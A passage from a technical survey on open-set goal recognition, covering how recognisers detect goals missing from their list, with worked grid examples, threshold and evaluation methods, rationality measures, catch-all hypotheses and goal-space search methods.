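where d_i is the input's distance from that class's average. (The printed algorithm leaves out part of the Weibull formula and would penalise inputs for being close to the class, so the version here follows the paper's text.) The activation that the known classes lose goes to an extra "unknown" class, and softmax then runs over all the classes, including the extra one. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" comes first, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

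For example, a hypothetical recogniser has three goals with activations of 6, 3 and 1, and α = 3. Ordinary softmax gives the first goal a probability of 95%. If the behaviour is so far from the averages of the first two goals that F is 0.9 for both, the first goal keeps 40% of its activation and the second keeps 70%, leaving activations of 2.4, 2.1 and 1. The 4.5 removed from them becomes the activation of the unknown class. Softmax then gives the unknown class a probability of 80% and the first goal 10%. If F were zero for both, the first goal's probability would be 94%.

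Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network that recognised 1,000 kinds of object. The test had 50,000 images of those objects, 15,000 images from 360 other categories, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than softmax without one. It was poor at rejecting unknown classes that were slight variations on known ones, such as another species of shark. Fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images but also more known ones.

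OpenMax is now mainly of historical interest as a detector. *SphOR* (2025) compares how well methods separate known from unknown classes on small-image benchmarks, using AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, OpenMax scores 69.5, while the best methods score 94.2. The table lists two results for MLS, which simply uses the highest raw activation: 67.7 and 93.6, both with the same basic network architecture. This suggests that much of the progress came from better network training rather than a cleverer rejection rule.

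### Results on activities and requests

Activity recognition is closer to goal recognition than object recognition is, because its data are sequences of behaviour. In *Hi-OSCAR*, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) recorded 19 activities with motion sensors on people's lower backs and forearms. Their system arranges the known activities in a tree, with similar activities close together, and chooses between two branches at each fork. It treats a ten-second stretch of movement as unknown if the choices along its path were too uncertain on average. It can also report how far down the tree a rejected stretch got, which gives a rough idea of what the activity resembles.

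The researchers left out one activity at a time, trained the system on the other 18 and tested whether it noticed the missing one. The results, now with AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1, varied enormously:

| Activity left out | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dragging a heavy bag | 0.898 |
| Cycling | 0.887 |
| Sitting | 0.777 |
| Riding a tram | 0.659 |
| Walking | 0.524 |
| Punching | 0.503 |
| Running | 0.295 |

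The average over all 19 activities is about 0.66. A score of 0.295 for running means a stretch of running looked more novel than a stretch of known activity only about 30% of the time, which is much worse than chance. McCarthy and colleagues note that the activities with the lowest scores all closely resemble others in the data. The system probably mistook running for one of these similar activities with high confidence, and a score based on uncertainty cannot detect that kind of error.

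This did not show in accuracy on the known activities, where the system's F₁ score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 whichever activity was missing. OpenNet, an older method, scored 0.731 on running but 0.631 on dragging. So how hard an unlisted activity is to detect may depend on the detector.

A smaller test in *AnomaSense* (2026) is more encouraging. Its sensor system selects movements to analyse using a trigger that needs no labelled examples. The trigger responded to three activities that were new to the recogniser: opening and closing a drawer, shaking a bottle of correction fluid, and pulling a zip. In the system's internal representation, each formed its own cluster, separate from the 20 known activities. All the recordings of the new activities came from one participant.

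Dialogue systems have to detect requests they were not designed to handle, which developers call *out-of-scope intents*. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a conventional classifier handles the requests it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to a language model. The language model chooses one of the classifier's top candidates or labels the request "out of scope". A request that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence never reaches the language model. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) also tests language models without a separate threshold, by including an out-of-scope label in the prompt along with the list of intents.

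The first of these dialogue systems trains its language model without any real out-of-scope requests. It pairs an ordinary request with a list of candidates that excludes the correct one, and makes "out of scope" the right answer. The designer of a goal recogniser could do the same by removing the true goal from the list in some training examples.

None of this work addresses goal recognition itself. An activity recogniser identifies what someone is doing now, and a dialogue system has the user's own words, but a goal recogniser has to infer an outcome that the actor has not yet reached. Zurek and colleagues' robot arm, which measured in absolute terms how well each target explained the person's movements, comes closer to goal recognition than any system in this section.

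### Setting a threshold while the actor is still moving

A goal recogniser usually has to decide before the actor has finished, when the behaviour may still fit several goals. On the grid, the first three moves north are part of a shortest path to A, so no sensible threshold could reveal that the actor is heading for an unlisted C. The fourth move is the first that fits neither A nor B, but it could also be a mistake by an actor who is heading for A and has gone one row too far.

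The choice of threshold is therefore a choice of how many such mistakes to tolerate, as the following table shows for β = 1.

| Threshold on A's likelihood | Move at which the recogniser rejects the list | Rows an actor heading for A may overshoot without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4th | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5th | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6th | 2 |
| 0.001 | 7th | 3 |

In this example, each additional mistake the observer tolerates delays detection by one move. A better threshold cannot remove this trade-off, because the two actors behave identically until one of them turns.

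An actor can pursue some unlisted goals without ever making a suspicious move. If the actor wants to reach (0,3), every step it takes is also a good step towards A. The only clue is that it stops there, and a recogniser that looks only at moves will miss that. This is one reason for the duration limits in Avrahami-Zilberbrand's library.

An observer can set the threshold by running the recogniser on actors whose goals are known to be on the list. McCarthy and colleagues use a similar method to decide how far down the tree to go, and their system can stop at a fork if the choice there is more uncertain than, say, 99% of the choices that the known activities produced at the same fork. When observations are partial, the observer should compare them with paths at a similar stage. Under a model that assigns a probability to every possible path, long paths are less likely than short ones even when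 they fit perfectly, so a single threshold would eventually reject every actor.

Checking after every move also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of rejecting a listed goal and the checks are independent, ten checks will produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of runs. Checks on the same path are not independent, so the true figure will usually be lower, but it can still be far above 5%. A simple remedy is to record the lowest score that the best listed goal reaches in each test run and set the threshold so that only 5% of those scores fall below it.

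Estimating a 5% limit takes a fair amount of data, because even with 200 test runs it depends on only the ten worst. GRAIL trained each of its maze policies on seven demonstrations. These would be far too few to estimate the limit for one goal, even if the observer had not already used them for training.

The observer must also decide how much of the path to score. GRAIL averages the error over every step so far, so a long, normal beginning can hide a recent change. Suppose an actor matches a listed goal perfectly for 15 steps and then has a squared error of 2 on each of the next five. The average error is 0.5 over the whole path but 2 over the last five steps. A short window reacts faster but gives more weight to brief lapses. On three activities, McCarthy and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.774 with ten-second windows and 0.681 with five-second ones. The five-second network was also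 smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

When a recogniser is unsure, it is often best to wait. *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (Daniels and Metaxas, 2022) describes a robot that identifies what type of room it is in. When its confidence is low, the robot determines whether it has seen too little of the room or whether the room is unlike any known type. It looks from another angle if it has seen too little, and asks a person for help if the room is unfamiliar. A goal recogniser could use its absolute scores to make a similar distinction. It should keep watching if several goals fit well and reject the list if none does.

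### Measuring detection

A recogniser that rejects everyone will catch every unlisted goal and be useless. An evaluation of an open-set recogniser therefore needs several measures:

- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unlisted goal looks more novel than a randomly chosen run with a listed one. It does not depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing scores but not for predicting how a particular system will behave.
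- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of runs with listed goals that the recogniser rejects.
- **Detection delay** is the time between the first action that no listed goal explains well and the alarm. Runs that never trigger an alarm need a separate count, and so do alarms that come too early.
- **Accuracy on listed goals after rejection** is the share of runs with listed goals in which the recogniser both accepts the list and names the right goal.

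*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) also uses a combined measure, the Open-Set Classification Rate. This is the area under a curve that plots accuracy after rejection against the share of unlisted cases that the system wrongly accepts, across all thresholds. Comparing papers requires checking their definitions, because "false positive" can mean either a listed case that the system rejected or an unlisted one that it accepted.

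The following table is invented. It shows 150 runs of a recogniser with two goals on its list.

| True goal | Reported A | Reported B | Rejected the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 3 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 40 | 6 | 50 |
| Unlisted | 14 | 4 | 32 | 50 |

The recogniser detects 32 of the 50 unlisted goals, or 64%. It rejects 11 of the 100 runs with listed goals, so its false-alarm rate is 11%. It names the right goal in 82 of those 100 runs, so its accuracy on listed goals after rejection is 82%. If the evaluation left out the rejected runs, accuracy would rise to 82 out of 89, or 92%, and the recogniser could raise it further by rejecting every difficult run. The table also shows that the recogniser labels most of the unlisted goals it misses as A.

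Of the 43 rejections, 32 are correct, but that proportion is high only because a third of the runs have unlisted goals. If only one run in a hundred had an unlisted goal, the same recogniser would produce 64 correct rejections and 1,089 false ones in 10,000 runs, so about 94% of its rejections would be wrong.

### Withholding one goal at a time

The simplest way to test rejection is the method McCarthy and colleagues use for activities. The tester removes one goal from the list, runs the recogniser on actors pursuing the missing goal and on actors pursuing the remaining ones, and records the measures above. The tester then puts the goal back and repeats this with the next one.

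A test that removes a goal from the list must also remove everything the recogniser learned from that goal. A classifier with one output per goal must be retrained for each test, and the threshold must be reset without the missing goal's data. Planning-based recognisers are much easier to test. Removing a word from Ramírez and Geffner's list of twenty does not change the plan costs for the other nineteen, so a researcher can store those costs and run all twenty tests without calling the planner again. GRAIL's separate policies can be reused in the same way.

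The results should include a figure for each goal, because an average of 0.66 would not have shown that McCarthy and colleagues' system was worse than chance on running. It would also help to report how close each missing goal is to the nearest listed goal. An actor heading for (0,8) looks much like one heading for (0,9), and failing to tell them apart is less serious than failing to notice an actor going the other way.

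Real leftover data can be a less reliable test than withheld goals, although it may seem more realistic. Some activity datasets have a "null" class for unlabelled periods, and McCarthy and colleagues warn that these periods may contain some of the listed activities. A detector would then be marked wrong for recognising them correctly.

Withholding one goal is a fairly gentle test. Scheirer and colleagues measure the *openness* of a problem as

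1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

where the target classes are those the system has to identify. When 18 of 19 activities are known, openness is only 1.4%. Withholding half the goals at once would be harder, and probably closer to conditions in which the observer knows little about the actor. Even then, the missing goals would come from a list that somebody had written, so the test can't show how the recogniser would handle a goal that its model has no way to express.

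The tester also must not choose the threshold using the same withheld goals that are used to evaluate it. Bendale and Boult set theirs using a sample of unknown images, but described this as basic calibration, since no experiment can optimise a threshold for every input a system might receive. For a goal recogniser, a reasonable compromise is to set the threshold using some of the withheld goals and report results on others.

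## Telling an unlisted goal from irrational behaviour or a faulty model

When no listed goal fits the actor's behaviour, the list may be incomplete, but the actor may also be behaving irrationally or the observer's model may be faulty. On the grid without C, six moves north give A a likelihood of 0.0025 if the observer expects a careful actor (β = 1) and 0.35 if the observer expects a careless one (β = 0.1). The first observer will suspect an unlisted goal, while the second will not find it strange that an actor heading for A went three rows too far.

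### Rival causes of a misfit

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give three reasons why an actor might seem irrational. It may be trying to deceive the observer, it may really be irrational ("mad or drunk"), or it may care about something the observer did not expect, as when someone takes a longer route to stay in the shade. An unlisted goal is not among the three. In one of their examples, the candidate goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, and the actor heats the oven. Masters and Sardina conclude that this is irrational whatever the goal, since it helps with none of the three dishes. But heating the oven would make sense if the actor wanted to bake a cake.

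Inefficient behaviour is weak evidence that the goal is missing from the observer's list. According to *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, people in one set of experiments often recognised the goal of a movement quickly and correctly when the movement was far from optimal, and took longer when it was optimal.

The actor may have abandoned its goal, in which case its path will fit that goal at first and then stop fitting it. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) lists several papers, which Pereira wrote with Oren and Meneguzzi, that use suboptimal steps to detect when an actor has abandoned a commitment. Causes can also combine, as when the actor abandons one goal for another that is not on the list.

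The domain model may be wrong. Suppose a wall that the observer doesn't know about runs along the east side of the first column, from row 0 to row 5. An actor heading for A then has to go north to (0,6) before it can turn east, so the six moves north are part of the shortest route. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) deals with models whose author is unsure of some details, such as whether lighting a gas burner requires pressing a spark button. The author marks each uncertain condition or effect as possible. K such marks give 2^K versions of the model, so the recogniser makes optimistic assumptions instead of testing every version. It can allow for a faulty model this way, but it still requires the true goal to be on the list.

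Faulty observations can also cause a misfit. In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, a missed action can never make a goal fit worse. With fewer observed actions to match, the best plan that complies can be no worse than before, and the best plan that does not comply can be no better. An observer who misses the last three of the six moves north will give A a likelihood of 0.5 and notice nothing wrong. Missed actions therefore tend to hide an unlisted goal from this kind of recogniser, whereas a sensor that reports moves the actor never made can create a misfit. With a strict plan library, a missed action may also create a misfit by breaking the only sequence the library would accept.

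One path is rarely enough to tell these causes apart. The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause and an observation that would support it.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Careless actor | Scattered mistakes, with progress towards a listed goal in between | The actor makes similar mistakes when its goal is known |
| Biased actor | The same departure from the best route each time | The departure appears whatever the goal |
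| Abandoned goal | A good fit up to some point and a poor fit afterwards | The actor turns back or does not resume |
| False observations | Isolated or impossible steps | A second sensor disagrees |
| Wrong domain model | A detour at one particular place | Other actors make the same detour |
| Deception | Moves towards one listed goal and then another | The detours stop when the actor thinks nobody is watching |
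| Unlisted goal | Steady progress, but not towards anything on the list | The actor reaches the same place efficiently from different starting points |

Observing the actor from different starting points is particularly useful, because an actor with a habit of walking north will go north from almost anywhere, while one that wants to reach C will go west if it starts at (4,9). Deception is harder to identify, because a skilled deceiver can imitate any of the other patterns. Masters and Sardina cite an experiment in which people who drew deceptive paths typically settled on spirals or zigzags, which would look different from six straight moves north.

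### A measure of rationality

Masters and Sardina wanted a recogniser to become less confident when the actor behaves erratically, but they found that Ramírez and Geffner's formula can make it more confident. If one path is more wasteful than another by the same amount for every goal, the formula gives the leading goal a higher probability on the more wasteful path. In one of their examples, an actor takes an efficient route towards a goal and then starts walking in circles, returning to the same cell each time. At β = 0.1, the probability of that goal rises from 42% on the actor's first visit to the cell to 48% on its tenth.

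The effect also occurs on the grid without C, where the later moves count equally against A and B. At β = 1, A's probability rises only slightly, from 97.97% after four moves to 98.20% after nine. *Expecting the unexpected*, a later version of the work, acknowledges that such anomalies may become noticeable only when the actor is highly irrational.

Their remedy begins with a *rationality measure*:

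RM = max over G of c(G) / c(G, O)

Here c(G) is the lowest cost of any plan for goal G, and c(G, O) is the lowest cost of any plan for G that includes the observations. Vered and her co-authors used the same ratio to score goals, but Masters and Sardina take its highest value across the listed goals, before any normalisation. The measure is 1 if the behaviour is efficient for at least one listed goal, and it falls as the behaviour becomes less efficient for all of them.

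The measure then sets β for the current observations:

P(G | O) = α · e^(−βΔ), with β = RM^γ

The positive constant γ determines how quickly the recogniser's confidence falls. The formula also replaces Ramírez and Geffner's 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)) with a plain exponential, which removes the anomaly. In the circling example with γ = 2, the leading goal's probability falls from 98% to 34%, almost an even split between three goals. For another actor, who zigzags across the grid, Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1 gives one goal 98% and, a few steps later, a different goal more than 99%. The new formula gives these goals 63% and 60% at the same two points.

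On the grid without C, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Moves north | Rationality measure | β (γ = 2) | Probability of A, original formula with β = 1 | Probability of A, adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 98% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 98% | 81% |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 98% | 68% |

The adjusted formula is better here because its confidence falls as the actor walks away from both goals. But it still ranks A first, because, as Masters and Sardina prove, for any positive β it ranks the goals in the same order as Ramírez and Geffner's formula. The probabilities still add up to one over the list, so a flat result could mean that several goals fit well or that none does. The rationality measure itself distinguishes these cases, and Masters and Sardina suggest using a very low value to flag an actor for closer surveillance.

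The name "rationality measure" is somewhat misleading, because the measure depends on the list as well as the actor. With C on the list, the same six moves have a measure of 1, since they lie on a shortest path to C, but the actor is no more rational than before. Adding goals can only raise the measure or leave it unchanged. A low value therefore shows that the list and the behaviour do not match, but not whether the problem is in the list or the behaviour.

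### Inferring β together with the goal

Masters and Sardina compute a single β from the best-fitting goal. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, instead infer β jointly with what the person wants. If every hypothesis needs a low β to explain the behaviour, they take this as a sign that the right hypothesis is missing.

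Suppose an observer of the grid considers only two values of β, 0.1 and 1, and initially thinks them equally likely. After six moves north, the probability that β is 0.1 is 99.3% if the actor is heading for A, nearly 100% if it is heading for B, and only 38% if it is heading for C. The observer would therefore suspect a missing hypothesis if C were unlisted, but not if it were listed.

The work by Bobu and colleagues concerns a robot arm that learns how a person wants it to carry out a task. Each hypothesis is a list of weights θ on features of the movement, such as the cup's distance from the table. The probability of a trajectory x is

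P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ e^(−β θ·Φ(x′))

where Φ(x) contains the trajectory's total for each feature, and θ·Φ(x) multiplies these totals by their weights and adds them up. The sum runs over 1,500 sample trajectories. Doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, so the researchers require θ to have length 1. Otherwise, the values of β for different hypotheses would not be comparable.

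The robot in the demonstration experiments considered 19 combinations of weights on three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. For each combination it considered nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table. Bobu and colleagues varied the instructions, with these results:

- When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with a high β. Combining all 12 still gave the correct weights, but with a β of about 1 instead of the 100 that the clearest demonstration gave, because two people had come too close to the laptop.
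- When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the robot's features, the probability spread over all the combinations at the lowest values of β. This was the intended warning.
- When they did this from a different starting position, some paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From such a path, the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop.
- When they kept the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the mathematically best path drops it to table height immediately. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the weights, although all 12 together did.

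The last two cases show opposite errors. The robot can miss an unlisted objective because a known feature stands in for a missing one, and it can mistake a known objective for an unlisted one because people pursue it differently from the way the model predicts. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of human behaviour. They also note that a richer set of hypotheses may always contain one that explains a single demonstration, so the robot would need many varied demonstrations to detect that none explains them all.

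They developed a faster version for a person who pushes the arm while it is moving. It estimates β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which the push can vary, and λ is the weight on effort. A push straight down efficiently brings the cup nearer the table, so β is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup comes down slightly, β is low, and the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot then learns less from that push.

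In a test with 12 new participants who each made single corrections, β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. Another study with 12 participants compared estimating β with treating every correction as fully explained. When the model lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted. When the model included the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with β estimation. They did not report that the robot understood or completed the task better, which is unsurprising because ignoring a correction doesn't reveal what the person meant by it.

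The results support using β as a warning sign, at least for a few features and simple movements. The studies were small, and the researchers told participants what to demonstrate or correct. An observer of an unfamiliar actor would not know what the actor was trying to do.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Another approach is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, "none of the listed goals", with its own prior and likelihood. The probabilities of the listed goals then no longer have to sum to 100%.

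The idea of a catch-all comes from the philosophy of science, where the true theory may be one that nobody has thought of. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) recounts that Abner Shimony discussed a catch-all in 1970 as a way for Bayesian reasoners to stay open-minded, and suggested giving it no numerical prior. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking part of its probability. He was not satisfied with this, because later theories would get ever smaller priors. If the catch-all started at 5% and each new theory took half of what was left, the fifth would start at about 0.16%.

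Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella. She believes a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive, which favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one. Yet even a careless kitchen would produce that result only about three times in 10,000. The inspector then thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips are contaminated and always come out positive. If she had given this a prior of 1% and split the rest equally between the two kitchen types, its posterior would be about 98%.

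Contaminated strips are a definite hypothesis with a likelihood of 1. The catch-all has no content beyond "none of the above", so it makes no particular prediction. To use one on the grid, the observer has to give it a likelihood, and the result depends heavily on the choice. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 5%, A and B share the other 95% equally, and β is 1. After six moves north, the results are:

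| What the observer takes "none of these" to mean | Likelihood of the six moves | Posterior probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| The actor picks one of four directions at random each time | 1/4096 | 1% |
| The actor is heading for one of the 97 other cells, all equally likely | 0.24 | 91% |
| The actor is as likely to make these six moves as not | 0.5 | 95% |

In the first case the observer concludes that the actor is heading for A, and in the other two that the goal is unlisted. The prior probability of an unlisted goal matters less than the likelihood. With a likelihood of 0.5, even a 1% prior gives a posterior of 80%, while with the random walk a 50% prior gives only 16%.

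Part of the difference comes from comparing likelihoods on different scales. The likelihood of a random walk falls by a factor of four with each move. Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares only two plans, so when β is zero, meaning the actor has no preference for more efficient plans, it gives 0.5 however many moves the actor has made. The actual chance that such an actor would walk straight north is 1/4096. An observer could avoid this mismatch by scoring the listed goals move by move as well.

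Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the catch-all as the set of all probability functions that no explicit hypothesis covers, and do not assign it a single likelihood. On the grid, its likelihood could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its posterior anywhere from 0 to 98%. This accurately describes what the observer knows, but the observer cannot reach a conclusion until someone narrows the range.

When someone proposes a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses unchanged. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their proposal loses a standard Bayesian guarantee that predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis, and offers a version that preserves a form of that guarantee. The danger is that people can endlessly propose new hypotheses tailored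 to past data. An observer can always invent a goal that fits the moves so far, so it is safer to judge a new goal only by how well it predicts later moves.

### Can behaviour alone reveal a goal?

More observations would help with many of these problems, but there is a limit to what they can settle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never separate what an actor wants from how irrationally it pursues it. They give the observer every advantage, including perfect knowledge of what the actor would do in every possible situation. This complete description of its behaviour is the policy π. A reward function R represents what the actor wants, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the actor's skills, habits and biases. The observer's task is to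 find a pair for which

p(R) = π.

For any reward function there is a planner that satisfies this equation, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. Three explanations are available for any actor:

- It wants nothing and acts purely from habit.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, and is perfectly rational.
- It wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always makes the worst possible choice.

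A preference for simpler explanations is not enough to rule out the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that explains the behaviour is enough to produce the policy, because running the planner on the reward function generates it. Each of the absurd explanations takes only a few more lines to write down once the policy is available, so no correct explanation can be much simpler than they are.

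A realistic explanation of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify many particular biases. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention that irrelevant numbers influence the price people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a realistic explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite but plans as if to avoid it.

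The weakest step is the claim that realistic explanations are longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation was very short. But the mirror-image explanation does not depend on the conjecture, and in any ordinary language it is about as simple as the original.

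Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, combined with enough data, will let an observer infer the rest. People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone.

### Assumptions that help

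Goal recognisers already make assumptions of this kind. Ramírez and Geffner's formula requires β to be positive, which means it assumes the actor prefers more efficient plans. This excludes an actor that walks towards C because it wants to be as far from C as possible. Restricting goals to facts about the world also excludes an actor whose only aim is to make the moves it makes. These assumptions are modest for most actors, but they don't settle whether the actor on the grid is careless or has an unlisted goal.

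To decide between the two, the observer needs a rough estimate of how careless the actor is. The best evidence is how the actor behaves when its goal is known, for example when someone has asked it to go to a particular place. Suppose one in ten of the actor's moves on such trips led away from its destination. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1%, so it is unlikely to have gone three rows past A by accident. If half its moves led away, the chance is 12.5%, and A remains quite plausible. Masters and Sardina similarly suggest that an actor's rationality measure on one problem could help predict how efficiently it will behave on the next.

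The goals on these earlier trips must be known independently. Suppose the observer estimates β from ordinary trips using a recogniser that lists only A and B, but the actor always goes to C. The observer will conclude that the actor is extremely careless and set β close to zero. The likelihood of A will then stay near 0.5 whatever the actor does, so the observer will never detect that a goal is missing.

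The 0.1% figure also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is not true of a biased actor. Someone who likes to walk along the western edge might make all three extra moves for that reason, and their combined probability would then be much higher. Elhadad and colleagues' GRAIL can learn such habits, but only from demonstrations of listed goals. For an unfamiliar actor, the observer may have to estimate carelessness from other actors, and the reliability of the conclusion will depend on how similar they are.

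## Searching a goal space built from the facts of the domain

An observer who concludes that a goal is missing from the list still has to identify it. One approach does not use the list. A goal is a set of facts from the domain model, so the model implicitly defines every goal that can be expressed in its vocabulary, including BAD in the lettered-blocks example.

### The size of the space

A goal that requires several facts at once is a *conjunction* of those facts. With 20 facts, there are 20 possible goals with one fact, 190 with two and 1,140 with three, or 1,350 in total. If goals can be any size, each fact is either in the goal or not, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible goals.

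| Facts in the model | Goals with up to three facts | Goals of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | 20,875 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 166,750 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Ramírez and Geffner's method runs a planner twice per goal. At one second per run, the 1,350 smaller goals for 20 facts would take 45 minutes, and the full set would take more than 24 days.

The number of possible goals is often much smaller, because some facts exclude others. If the 20 facts are the positions of four packages that can each be in one of five places, only 1,295 conjunctions are possible. On the 10×10 grid, the 100 facts about the actor's position give 100 goals, since the actor can be in only one cell at a time. But if the model also records which cells the actor has visited, all of those facts can be true together, and the space has the full 10³⁰ goals.

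The 100 positions are few enough to score one by one. With β = 1 and equal priors, C has a probability of about 4% after six moves north, as do (0,6), (0,7) and (0,8). The probability of A, which reached 98% when C was missing from a short list, is now about 0.01%. Scoring every position removes the false confidence in A, but it also loses the confident, correct answer that the recogniser gave when the list was A, B and C. The output is still useful, because the 40 cells in the four northernmost rows have a combined probability of 94%.

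Scoring every goal is impractical in larger spaces, so a recogniser has to rule out many goals at once, score each fact separately, or sample a few goals.

### Ruling out goals that the actions cannot serve

*A Sound and Fast Goal Recognizer* (Lesh and Etzioni, 1995) describes a system that recognizes goals by elimination. It monitors the Unix commands a person types and discards every goal that those commands could not serve. It allows for inefficient plans but assumes that every action contributes to the goal, either directly or by making a later action possible.

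The recogniser represents this with a graph whose nodes are the observed actions, the kinds of action the person might still take, and the goals. It starts with links between all of them and then does the following:

1. It removes a link if the first action has no effect that the second action or the goal needs.
2. It removes links that would have a later action support an earlier one.
3. It removes a goal if any observed action no longer has a path of links to it.
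4. It removes a kind of future action that no longer has a path to any remaining goal.
5. It repeats these steps until nothing more can go.

Suppose a user opens the folder "papers" and then searches the file paper.tex for the word "motivating". The recogniser drops the goal of finding a free printer, because neither command helps with that. It also drops the goal of finding a file named paper.tex, because someone who only wanted the file would have no reason to search its contents. It keeps the goal of finding a file that is named paper.tex and contains "motivating".

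Lesh and Etzioni prove that, under their assumptions, the procedure never discards a goal that is consistent with the actions. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input. It can leave some inconsistent goals in the graph, although it left none in their experiments.

They tested the recogniser on students who had to achieve goals described in English. The candidate set had 249 *goal schemas*, goals with blanks in them, such as "find a file named ___". Of these, 129 concerned finding files, 15 were other tasks and 105 were pairs of those 15. The recogniser took an average of 1.4 seconds to process each command on a workstation of the time. A schema covers any number of specific goals, but the researchers wrote all 249 schemas themselves and the true goal was always an instance of one of them, so the experiment was open-set only in what could fill the blanks.

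For larger spaces, Lesh and Etzioni propose storing only the boundaries of the set of consistent goals. If the weakest consistent goal is to find a file containing "motivating", and the strongest is to find one that also has a name ending in ".tex" and is over a month old, the recogniser need not store the goals in between. They identify a class of goals for which checking n goals is enough to determine which of 2ⁿ goals are consistent. With 20 conditions, 20 checks would cover more than a million goals. This saving depends on the structure of the goals and does not extend to every set of facts.

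The recogniser often ended with many possible goals. When students looked for a file named "core", 155 of the 249 schemas remained, because changing folders and listing files are useful for almost any task involving files. Lesh and Etzioni therefore also look for a part that all the remaining goals share. In the search for a ".tex" file containing "motivating", 37 schemas remained, but all 37 involved finding a file that contained some word. The recogniser found this common part after four commands on average, about 12 commands before the students finished. A program could start helping with the search at that point without knowing the rest of the goal.

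### Goal graphs

*Goal Recognition through Goal Graph Analysis* (Hong, 2001) starts from what the actor has already achieved. The recogniser builds a graph with three layers for each moment: the facts that are true at that moment, the goals that those facts fully or partly satisfy, and the observed action. The next layer of facts contains the action's effects and all the facts it left unchanged.

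To test a goal, the recogniser follows the links backwards from the goal's facts to the actions that produced them, then to the actions that made those actions possible, and so on. If most of the observed actions contributed to the goal, the goal is *consistent*. Hong used a threshold of two thirds in the experiments, so this recogniser, unlike Lesh and Etzioni's, tolerates some irrelevant actions.

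In one of Hong's examples, a dictionary is at home and a briefcase is at the office. The actor takes the briefcase home, puts the dictionary in it and carries the briefcase back. All three actions contribute to moving the dictionary to the office, so that is the recognised goal. The actor has only partly achieved another possible goal, keeping the dictionary at the office, because Hong defines that goal as requiring the dictionary to be out of the briefcase. If the actor then takes the dictionary out, keeping it at the office becomes the better explanation because it accounts for this action too.

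Hong tested the system on data from Lesh and Etzioni's university, where about five people had attempted each of 14 goals. The recogniser's final answers included the given goal in 13 cases. In the remaining case, the goal was to find a printer that was out of paper, and the commands never achieved it. The table compares the number of goals left at the end for the four tasks that both papers report.

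| Task | Left by Lesh and Etzioni's recogniser | Left by Hong's recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Find a file named "core" | 155 | 4 |
| Find a ".tex" file containing "motivating" | 37 | 1 |
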